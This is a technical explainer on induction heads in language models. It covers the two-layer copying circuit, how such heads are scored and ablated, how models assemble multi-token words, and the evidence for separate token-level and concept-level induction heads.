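# Token-level, concept-level and other variants of induction heads

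## How induction heads copy from context

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues patterns already present in the text. It finds where the current item occurred before and copies whatever followed it. For example, if "waxwing" has appeared in a passage and "w" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "ax" comes next. It can do this even for a word that was not in the training data, because the word only needs to have appeared earlier in the text.

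Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) first described these heads in toy models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Researchers have since applied the name to heads that fit the original description more loosely. Some match on meaning, some respond only when several tokens match, and some lower the probability of a repeated token instead of raising it. Researchers disagree about whether these are one mechanism in different settings or several related mechanisms, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the original circuit.

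### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues). "Waxwing" might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". At every position, the model produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

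Between input and output, each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, a list of numbers that stands for it, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

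$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. Since the layers only ever add, the final vector is a sum, and a researcher can pull one head's contribution out of it. The stream is also roomy. It has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a head typically works with 64 or 128, so different pieces of information can sit side by side in different subspaces. The induction circuit depends on that.

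An attention head does its work with four weight matrices. From the vector $x_t$ at the current position it computes a query, $W_Q x_t$, and from the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including the current one a key, $W_K x_j$. The attention score is their dot product, scaled by the size $d$ of the head:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{t,j}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head then writes into the stream at position $t$ the sum

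$$\sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

in which $W_V$ picks out what to take from position $j$ and $W_O$ fixes the form in which it lands.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these formulas split into two parts. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends there. The two circuits use separate weights, so one can study matching and copying separately, and in principle a model could change either circuit without changing the other. Nearly every variant of the induction head changes one of these two circuits.

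### The two-layer circuit

When a text contains "w ax wing" and later another "w", two heads in different layers combine to predict "ax" next.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "ax" it attends to "w", and its OV circuit writes a trace of "w" into the stream there, in a different subspace from the one that holds the identity of "ax". The position now carries two facts: the token is "ax", and it is "preceded by w". In the same way "wing" picks up "preceded by ax".
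2. In the later layer, at the second "w", the induction head computes its query from the current token. It computes its keys from the "preceded by" subspace. The score is high where the two agree, and they agree at "ax". The first "w" gets no such boost, because some other token came before it.
3. The induction head's OV circuit takes the identity of "ax", leaves the trace of "w" behind, and writes the result at the second "w" in a form that raises the logit of "ax".

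If the model then outputs "ax", the same steps at the new position lead to "wing", so the pair of heads can copy a passage of any length. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

An induction head chooses which position to attend to based on the token before that position, not the token at it, so the circuit works for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the weights and found that the heads' matching and copying matrices both had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as matrices that map each token onto itself tend to have.

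Induction takes two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it connects. In the first layer, the vector at "ax" encodes "ax" and perhaps its position, but not the "w" before it, so no first-layer head can select "ax" for having followed "w". A one-layer model can instead learn a fixed table of associations, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each makes a certain next token more likely, given the current token and some earlier one. Some can look a little like induction, as when a head at "R" attends back to " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely, but this happens only because training stored that particular association. A second-layer head can avoid this limit because the first layer's output feeds into its keys, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call K-composition.

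Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by giving heads the "preceded by" information without an earlier head. They added a trainable number to each head that sets how much the key at every position is mixed with the key at the position before. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models showed the jump in the use of context that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than usual.

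Induction heads do not always follow the simple rule of attending to the token after an earlier match. In a correction to their paper, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so some of the first induction heads studied already matched on more than one token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research examined a two-layer model with no MLPs, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues printed with their article. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's usefulness survived. The previous-token head kept 99%. For the induction head, the simple rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%, which left roughly a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

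A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" route in GPT-2, which stores position information in the residual stream. An earlier head at the second "w" attends to the first "w" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, "ax", just as it would in the other circuit. The two mechanisms belong to the same class if induction heads are defined by their behaviour, but not if they are defined by their weights.

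### Scoring, ablating and patching heads

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, because reading the weights becomes much harder once a model has MLPs. They count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures the first. Feed the model $N$ random tokens, then the same $N$ again, and average the attention that the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) takes the average over every token of the second copy except the last, which amounts to

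$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

where $A_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention weight that runs from token number $k$ of the second copy back to token number $k+1$ of the first. A head that always put all its attention in the right place would score 1. Laboratories differ in the details: Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) takes 50 tokens twice, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* takes 1,000.

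The copying score measures the second property. Olsson and colleagues calculated the head's direct effect on the logits, subtracted the average, kept only the increases, and computed the attended token's share of the total increase across the tokens in the sample. They rescaled this share to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token.

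Neither score has a natural cut-off, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the threshold chosen. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a purpose-built copying module had only 4, which fits the idea that induction heads exist to copy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to be in the top 5% on both scores. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 51 are in the top 5% on each score by definition, and 7 are in the top 5% on both. A model with low prefix-matching scores may still be able to repeat text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised prefix matching during training, and some models still learned to repeat random tokens by reading from neighbouring positions.

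Scores describe what a head does, but testing whether the model depends on it requires an intervention. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or its average value and measures how much worse the model performs. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses both replacements, ablates heads in order of their induction score, and compares the effect with that of ablating random heads outside the top 300. The result can depend on how the ablation is done. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but held the attention patterns of all other heads at their recorded values. Under that procedure, a previous-token head should appear to have almost no effect, because its role in the circuit is to influence where a later head attends.

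Activation patching is more selective. It copies a chosen activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. For example, if the second input is "b ax wing ... w", the previous-token head writes "preceded by b" at "ax". If patching that output into the run on the original text lowers the probability of "ax", the prediction depended on the head's record that "w" came before "ax". Barez and colleagues define the patched component's importance as the difference in a performance measure, such as the logit of the right answer, between the normal and patched runs.

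### Beyond exact copying

Olsson and colleagues deliberately defined induction heads narrowly, by their behavior on random tokens. They wanted to show that heads that pass this strict test also do more interesting things, so they picked out three from their largest model, which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. One head copied text literally, with a copying score of 0.89 and a prefix-matching score of 0.75.

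Another head matched words across translations. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended from each word to the earlier translations of the next word, so its attention pattern departed from a straight diagonal where the word orders differed. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

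Another head, with scores of 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying, handled abstract patterns. The researchers wrote lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit stands for one of four combinations: month and animal, month and fruit, colour and animal, or colour and fruit. At each colon, the head had to find an earlier line of the same type, even if the words were different. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with about 25% if it had attended to earlier labels indiscriminately.

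All three heads passed the random-token test, so the same heads did both literal copying and more abstract matching. Olsson and colleagues offered two explanations. Perhaps the general rule is "find something similar and continue by analogy", and literal copying is the special case where the two things are identical, much as copying English is translating English into English. Or perhaps the head always does the same simple thing, and the abstraction comes from its inputs. If earlier layers have already given an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, matching vectors also matches meaning. They could not decide between the two explanations in a model of that size. Much of the later work on variants addresses this question, often implicitly.

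They also found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores in models with more than 16 layers, and listed these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among their unexplained curiosities. A negative copying score alone does not establish that a head suppresses repeats, a behavior researchers have since studied as copy suppression. The score discards all decreases in the logits, so a head that lowers the attended token's logit and a head that only raises other tokens' logits can get equally negative scores.

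The paper is best known for its larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used this term for the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text, and measured it as the drop in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. In all 34 models except those with a single ordinary layer, the drop grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), and induction heads formed during the same period.

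The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is strongest in small attention-only models. In these models, which had up to six layers and no MLPs, ablation showed that almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Each head's effect is easier to measure there because the logits are close to a plain sum of what the heads contribute. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues rated the causal evidence as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that they contribute the majority. They had no ablations for the large models. Their evidence there was a handful of striking heads and the finding, from 14 or 15 snapshots per model, that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. They acknowledged these limits and said that other kinds of cooperation between heads might form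 in the same window and account for part of the improvement.

Later research counts against the broad reading. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) traced the learning of tasks from a few examples to a different set of heads, called function vector heads. This conflicts with the 2022 paper less directly than it seems to, because a drop in loss over a long text and success on a task with a few worked examples are different quantities. Still, the 2022 paper is not proof that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models. The circuit, the two scores and the small-model ablations have held up.

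### Three questions and four views

The circuit supplies three questions to put to any head that claims the name:

- What does it match? The original head matches one token exactly. The translation head matches something nearer to meaning.
- What does it copy? It might be the token it attends to, or some property of that token which later layers still have to turn into a word.
- What does it do to the prediction? The original head raises the copied token. A head could use the same match to lower it, or to affect the output only by way of other components.

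The QK circuit determines the answer to the first question, and the OV circuit determines the answer to the second. The third depends on the OV circuit and everything downstream of it. A head can be standard in one of these respects and unusual in another, so a single label is often misleading.

Explanations of induction also have to choose a unit of analysis. The head is the obvious choice because the architecture defines it, but training may not confine each function to a single head. The alternatives are a group of heads that work together; a feature, which is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property; a pair of features, one matched and one written; and a component of the weights, which may include parts of several heads. Barez and colleagues leave the choice open by defining a circuit as having nodes that can be either architectural parts or features.

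There are four views of these choices. In the first, the variants are separate kinds of head. Token induction heads copy the next token, concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, and a model has both. In the second, there is a single matching rule that varies in strictness and length, with n-gram heads at the long end. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this view. It measured attention in the model Mistral-7B, without ablation, and found that attention grows with the length of the matched context. In the third, the feature view, each variant is described by the properties it matches and the properties it writes, and the head is little more than the place where this happens. In the fourth, the variants are not divided by head at all, because one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one job.

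## How models represent words made of several tokens

Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into the four tokens "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", where the underscore stands for a space. None of these means north or east. A token induction head can still repeat the word, because it copies one token at a time and the tokens needn't mean anything. But a head that copies meanings needs a position where the residual stream holds the meaning of the whole word, and the tokenizer doesn't provide one.

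The example comes from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), which gives others that are just as awkward. "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter and four without, and "patrolling" becomes "pat" and "rolling". Names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg" raise the same difficulty with whole words, since the meanings of the individual words don't give the meaning of the phrase. Models handle these cases with few visible problems. Feucht and colleagues therefore proposed that training gives a model an implicit vocabulary of words, names and set phrases that it processes as units even though its tokenizer splits them. Researchers call combining the fragments into units detokenization.

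The obvious place for a model to represent a whole word is the word's last token. Attention only runs backwards, so at "Space" the model cannot yet distinguish the Space Needle from a space station. Earlier studies of factual recall had already found that models gather facts about a named thing at the final token of its name. Some names can be identified sooner. For example, "The Eiff" is probably enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

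### Probing the last token

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to see what information the last position holds. A linear probe is a single matrix, trained separately from the model, that takes a hidden state (the vector in the residual stream at one position after one layer) and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Each probe covered one layer and one offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead. For instance, the probe for layer 5 and offset −1 is trained to predict the previous token from the hidden state after layer 5. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They probed Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

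They tested the probes on two kinds of multi-token unit:

- **Subjects from CounterFact**, a dataset of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b.
- **Multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles**, about 256,000 tokens in all, with a word defined as anything between two spaces.

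On ordinary text, the probes got gradually worse at recovering the current and previous tokens across layers. At the last token of a CounterFact subject or a multi-token word, accuracy for that token and the preceding ones fell steeply within the early layers. This steep drop, called token erasure, appeared in both models.

The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a subject than at the last. When a subject was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it almost every time. So the last position loses information about the earlier tokens of the same word, not about preceding tokens in general. Named entities in Wikipedia showed the same pattern, which rules out the short CounterFact templates as the cause.

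Feucht and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the probes had seen too few names in training. Scarce training data should also hurt the probes' accuracy on the first and middle tokens of names. The test sequences were also about equally rare in the probes' training text whether or not they were subjects.

### The erasure score

They then turned the pattern into a score for any stretch of text. For a sequence that runs from position $p$ to position $q$ and has $n = q-p+1$ tokens, the erasure score is

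$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big] + \delta(q,0)}{2n+1}$$

The term $\delta(t,i)$ measures how much harder it is to recover the token at $t+i$ from the state at position $t$ at layer 9 than at layer 1. It equals the probability that the probe for offset $i$ gives the correct token at layer 1, minus that probability at layer 9. The weight $w(t,i)$ is +1 if the token at $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before the sequence begins. The separate term $\delta(q,0)$ raises the score if the last token has become harder to recover from its own position. Dividing by the number of terms, $2n+1$, makes the scores of long and short sequences comparable.

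Take "Calgary", which Llama-2 splits into "_Cal", "g" and "ary", in the phrase "go to Calgary". Suppose that every loss inside the word is 0.7 and every loss of an outside token is 0.1. (These values are invented for the illustration.)

| State at | Token to recover | Inside the word? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | yes | +0.7 |
| ary | g | yes | +0.7 |
| ary | _Cal | yes | +0.7 |
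| g | _Cal | yes | +0.7 |
| g | to | no | −0.1 |
| _Cal | to | no | −0.1 |
| _Cal | go | no | −0.1 |

The sum is 2.5, and dividing by seven gives about 0.36. If we score only "g" and "ary", "_Cal" is outside the sequence, so its two losses change sign. The total falls to −0.1, or −0.02 after dividing by five. The score is therefore higher for whole words than for their final tokens alone.

The score also depends on tokens outside the word, so it is not a pure measure of erasure. A three-token word has four positive terms out of seven, so losses inside the word can bring the score to 4/7 at most, or 0.57. The top sequence that Feucht and colleagues list for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, "Gottsche", has three tokens and scores 0.685. It can score that high only if the outside terms turn positive, which means that the tokens before the word became easier to recover between layers 1 and 9. The highest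 scores therefore combine this effect with the loss of fragments.

### Reading out an implicit vocabulary

To segment a document, the algorithm scores every possible sequence, then accepts sequences from highest score to lowest, skipping any that overlap one already accepted. Feucht and colleagues ran it on 500 documents at a time and averaged the scores of each multi-token sequence that occurred more than once. The resulting list is their estimate of the model's implicit vocabulary.

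For Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, the list had 1,808 sequences, of which about 31% were multi-token words and 14% were named entities, 44.9% in total. It included "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "intermittently", but also "enn State" and "0 Women". The list contained only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, probably in part because a sequence had to occur twice. On text from the Pile, the share of real words and entities fell to about 30%.

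The method did much worse on Llama-3-8b, recovering 892 sequences from the same articles. Only 5% of them were words or entities, and recall was near 0.1%. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model with a vocabulary four times as large has less need to assemble words, so its implicit units are longer phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". That may be right, but the highest-scoring stretch in one Llama-3 segmentation was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and an opening quotation mark, which is hard to see as a unit. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a true list of a model's units to check the results against.

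The read-out is also sensitive to its settings. Replacing layer 9 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 reduced recall for Llama-2-7b to 0.3% or less. The vocabulary lists are weak evidence for an implicit vocabulary, and the probe results are better evidence if read correctly.

### What a failed probe shows

"Erasure" suggests that the information is gone, but a linear probe can't establish that. The probe's failure shows that one matrix, trained to work at all positions, can no longer recover the token. The information could still be encoded in another form.

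*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard conditions on architecture and training, two different prompts give different final-layer states at the last token with probability one. The paper also compares the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and finds no two alike in any model tested. Strictly speaking, then, the state at "astern", the last token of "northeastern", still distinguishes that word from any other text ending in the same token.

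The theorem doesn't show what a trained model does with the information, because it also holds for a network with random weights that has learned no words. Nor does it provide a practical way to read the prompt from the last state. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm reconstructs prompts exactly, but it uses the states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats efficient computation as the hard part. An attention head is more limited than either algorithm because its value and output weights can only apply a linear map to the state, so information that no linear map can extract is effectively unavailable to it.

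Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, multiplied the last-token states of words in Llama-2-7b by the combined OV matrices of heads that copy tokens. Arithmetic on word forms, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing", was more accurate with the resulting vectors than with the raw states. Last-token states therefore still carry a good deal of information about how a word is written, which makes "erasure" too strong a word. This doesn't contradict the 2024 probes outright, because relating "code" to "coding" is a different task from naming the exact token two places back, and the test did not single out multi-token words.

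Losing the fragments also doesn't prove that a meaning has replaced them. The model may just drop information that is no longer useful. Halfway through "northeastern", the fragments so far are vital for predicting the next one, but after "astern" they are not. I would expect some loss for this reason alone, but it doesn't easily explain why the fragments stop being useful.

The next word depends on which word has just ended, so a model can do without that word's individual tokens only if its hidden state already identifies the word in some other way. Showing that it does requires direct evidence.

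### How early layers assemble words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) built nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, then tested whether a simple classifier could use Llama-2-7b's hidden states to distinguish the real words from the nonwords. At the last token, accuracy was near chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so the model registers when a word is complete, not just when its tokens often occur together.

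In a stricter test, Kaplan and colleagues took the last-token state of a multi-token word and inserted it, as if it were a single token, into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word, token by token, in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of words, no layer's state produced the word.

This result is compatible with token erasure if the state identifies the word and later layers can spell it. A probe is a single matrix and can't do the spelling, which would explain why the probes can't find "ort" in the state at "astern", even though a model can often write out every fragment of a word from such a state.

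Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found partial support for this reading. They trained one vector per layer to prompt a model to write out a name from its last-token state alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so the states do not just store recent tokens indiscriminately. Success depended mainly on how common the name was, and less on its length. For rarer names, the last token's state often did not hold the whole name, and averaging the states of all the name's tokens worked better. But the last token's state worked better than the average for getting from a landmark to its country, so it seems to be the better source for what a name refers to, even when it is worse for reproducing the name.

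Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention first gathers the earlier fragments of a word at its last token, and the MLPs then retrieve the word. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends to the first token more than a single-token word attends to its neighbour. In later layers, this attention falls by up to 90%. To test the MLPs' role, they split words that normally form one token and removed the MLP updates that resembled the intact word. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect. This test is slightly circular, because they used the same measure to choose the updates and to judge the outcome. In a better test, they split country names and asked the model for the capital. Accuracy was 88% normally, 74% with random updates removed and 41% with the updates resembling the intact name removed.

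Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the steps more precisely with activation patching. They also split single-token words, and compared the last fragment's state near the end of the network with that of the intact word. The split "po" + "or" succeeds, giving a state close to that of "poor", while "err" + "or" fails, ending up far from "error". Both splits end in the same fragment, so any difference in its state must come through attention. Across thousands of such pairs of splits in Llama-2-7b, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. For pairs of splits with the same first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the same patch closed 1% of the gap, and patching the layer's MLP output closed 53%. This indicates that attention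 brings in the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the current one.

Models need more layers to assemble longer words. Two-token words were largely assembled by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6, with the middle tokens relaying information from the first. The two steps appeared in all twelve models tested. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) looked for this process in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text, and found that first-layer attention favours nearby tokens, as assembly would require.

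Busigin and Pinter disagree that the MLP looks words up in a store. When they scaled the MLP's output up or down, the quality of the assembled word changed smoothly, with no threshold. This seems a weak argument, because adding a retrieved vector at half strength would also move the state part of the way. A more serious limit is that their method needs a single-token version of the word for comparison, so it can't be used on words like "northeastern", which have none. The evidence for those words is still the repetition test and the work on names.

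### Where a head should look for a meaning

If this account is right, a head that copies meanings should attend to the last token of an earlier word. Suppose a text contains "the northeastern coast" and later reaches "the" again. A token induction head attends to "_n" and raises the probability that it comes next. But "_n" carries almost none of the word's meaning, since at that point the word could still become "nice" or "narrow". The meaning is at the last token, "astern". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports heads that attend this way and calls them concept induction heads.

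On this account, such heads should sit in later layers than those that assemble words. They also need a different key from the one in the original circuit, where a previous-token head marks "_n" as preceded by "the" but "astern" as preceded by "he". To find "astern" from the second "the", a head needs a key that records what came before the whole word, or some other sign that the word belongs next. If a model fails to assemble a word, there should be no meaning at its last token to copy, so the model would have to repeat the word one token at a time.

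## The case for separate token and concept heads

If a language model stores a word's meaning at its last token, it can repeat "northeastern" in two ways. It can copy the four tokens one after another, or copy the meaning once and then spell the word out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues argue that language models do both, using token induction heads to copy tokens and concept induction heads to copy meanings. The two sets of heads work in parallel, so a model that loses one can often use the other.

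Translation is the clearest reason to expect concept heads separate from token heads. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English takes two. The tokens don't match one to one, and none of the French ones belongs in the English answer, so a head that copies one token at a time has nothing useful to copy. Feucht and colleagues looked for both kinds of head in four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their most detailed results are for Llama-2-7b.

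### Two routes in human reading

The name comes from the psychology of reading. According to the dual-route model, people can turn letters into sounds by rule, which works even for a word they have never seen. They can also recognise a familiar word as a whole and go straight to its meaning. Some of the evidence comes from brain injuries. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient with what psychologists call deep dyslexia, who read CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still reach the meanings of words but could not read the individual letters. In 1973 they described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which a reader has to sound words out. Since an injury can damage either way of reading and leave the other working, the two probably depend on different mechanisms.

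Someone copying a scrambled string of letters has to check each letter, but can copy a readable phrase several words at a time. In this analogy, letters correspond to tokens. A model should likewise need its token heads to copy nonsense, but be able to copy ordinary text with either token or concept heads.

The analogy suggests two predictions about language models, though it is not evidence about them. If Feucht and colleagues are right, removing the token heads should produce something like deep dyslexia, where the model preserves the meaning of a text but gets the wording wrong. Removing the concept heads should impair tasks that depend on meaning while leaving exact copying intact.

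### Finding concept heads with the token after next

To test these predictions, the researchers first needed a way to find the two sets of heads. They used activation patching on repeated text. Take "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals". The clean prompt is a run of random tokens followed by "cardinals", then a line break, then the same random tokens followed by "card". The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but its first half contains different random tokens and no "cardinals". The test has four steps:

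1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record one head's output at the last random token, just before the second "card".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and note the probability of "inals" after "card".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing that head's output at the same position with the recorded one.
4. Subtract the probability of "inals" in step 2 from its probability in step 3.

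Averaged over a set of concepts $C$, this gives the head's concept copying score. Write $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m$ for the tokens of a concept and $x'_n$ for the last random token of the second half. For head $h$ in layer $l$,

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P\big(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, head patched at } x'_n\big) - P\big(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}\big)\Big]$$

The concepts were 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, the dataset of factual prompts that the token erasure study also used.

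The score depends on $c_2$, two tokens after the patched position, because both kinds of head would raise the probability of the next token, "card". A token head would copy "card" alone, and a head that copied the whole word would also make "card" more likely because the word starts with it. Only the head that copied the whole word should raise the probability of "inals". A token head attends to the first "card", and the state there contains nothing about "inals" beyond a prediction from the text so far, because a position can't attend to later tokens. If a head's output at $x'_n$ makes "inals" more likely, the head has probably read from "inals" or a later token.

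For token heads, the researchers replaced the concept with a span of random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and measured the token that comes immediately next:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[P\big(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted, head patched at } x'_n\big) - P\big(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted}\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the set of random spans. Random spans have no meaning as a unit, so a head can score well here only by copying tokens. To make them, the researchers shuffled the tokens of real documents, which avoids vocabulary entries that the model rarely saw in training.

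A head could also raise $c_2$ by copying lists of tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised $r_2$, the second token of a random span. Some heads raised it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a concept. They call this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

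The comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses probabilities. The same increase in a token's logit raises its probability more when the token is already fairly likely. As an invented example, suppose "inals" has a probability of 1% after "card", and the second token of a random span has a probability of 0.01%. If a head raises the odds of each by 10%, the first gains about 0.1 percentage points and the second about 0.001. Some of the threefold gap could therefore arise because real words are more predictable than random spans. Measuring the change in logits would largely remove this problem.

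### What the two rankings look like

Scoring every head in a model for concept copying and for token copying gives two rankings that have little in common. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, although each model has a few heads that rank high on both. This is the first piece of evidence for two sets of heads, because if copying concepts were just a by-product of copying tokens well, the same heads should have come top in both rankings.

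The concept scores are very small. The highest in Llama-2-7b, for head 14.1 (layer 14, head 1), is 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point. That is roughly ten times the next head's score, so the ranking below first place depends on average gains of around a hundredth of a percentage point or less. A head with a low score may still be useful, because the test adds one head's output to a run in which no other head had access to the word, and the heads may have a much larger effect together. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, a set of slides by Feucht (2026), describes the concept heads as working together and gives this as the reason to study the top heads as a group.

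The rankings also differ in depth, but this is poor evidence that the two sets are separate. The top concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. An early-middle position makes sense for heads that read from assembled words and need later layers to spell them out, but the concept score also favours earlier heads. It is calculated by patching the head's output at $x'_n$ and measuring the prediction one position later, so another head in a later layer has to carry the information forward. A head in the final layer would therefore score zero whatever it copied. The token score doesn't have this restriction, because it is measured at the patched position.

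### Where the heads attend

Neither causal score directly shows where a head attends, so Feucht and colleagues measured attention separately. In one example, "windowpane" is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When Llama-2-7b reached the second "the" in a repeated phrase containing "the windowpane", its top token heads attended to "window" and its top concept heads attended to "ane".

They turned this observation into two scores. The next-token matching score, which is essentially the prefix-matching score, is a head's average attention from $x'_n$ back to $r_1$, the first token of the earlier random span. The last-token matching score is its average attention from $x'_n$ to $c_m$, the last token of the earlier concept, over equal numbers of two-, three-, four- and five-token concepts.

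Both scores use value-weighted attention. A head with nothing to copy often puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, where it reads a vector close to zero, so the raw weights can make an idle position look important. Value-weighting multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector that the head reads at that position, then rescales the results to add up to one:

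$$\tilde{A}_{t,j} = \frac{A_{t,j}\,\lVert W_V x_j \rVert}{\sum_{k \le t} A_{t,k}\,\lVert W_V x_k \rVert}$$

In Llama-2-7b, the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with the next-token matching score, and the concept copying score had a correlation of 0.44 with the last-token matching score. Both correlations were statistically significant, as were the corresponding ones in the other models. Squaring them shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 40% of the variation for tokens and 19% for concepts. Heads that copy concepts therefore tend to attend to the ends of words, but where a head attends leaves most of the variation in its copying score unexplained.

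The last-token matching scores were lower overall than the next-token ones. Feucht and colleagues say this is because attention can spread across a word's tokens. A model may guess "windowpane" after reading "window" and "p", in which case "p" already carries much of the word's meaning and attracts some of the attention.

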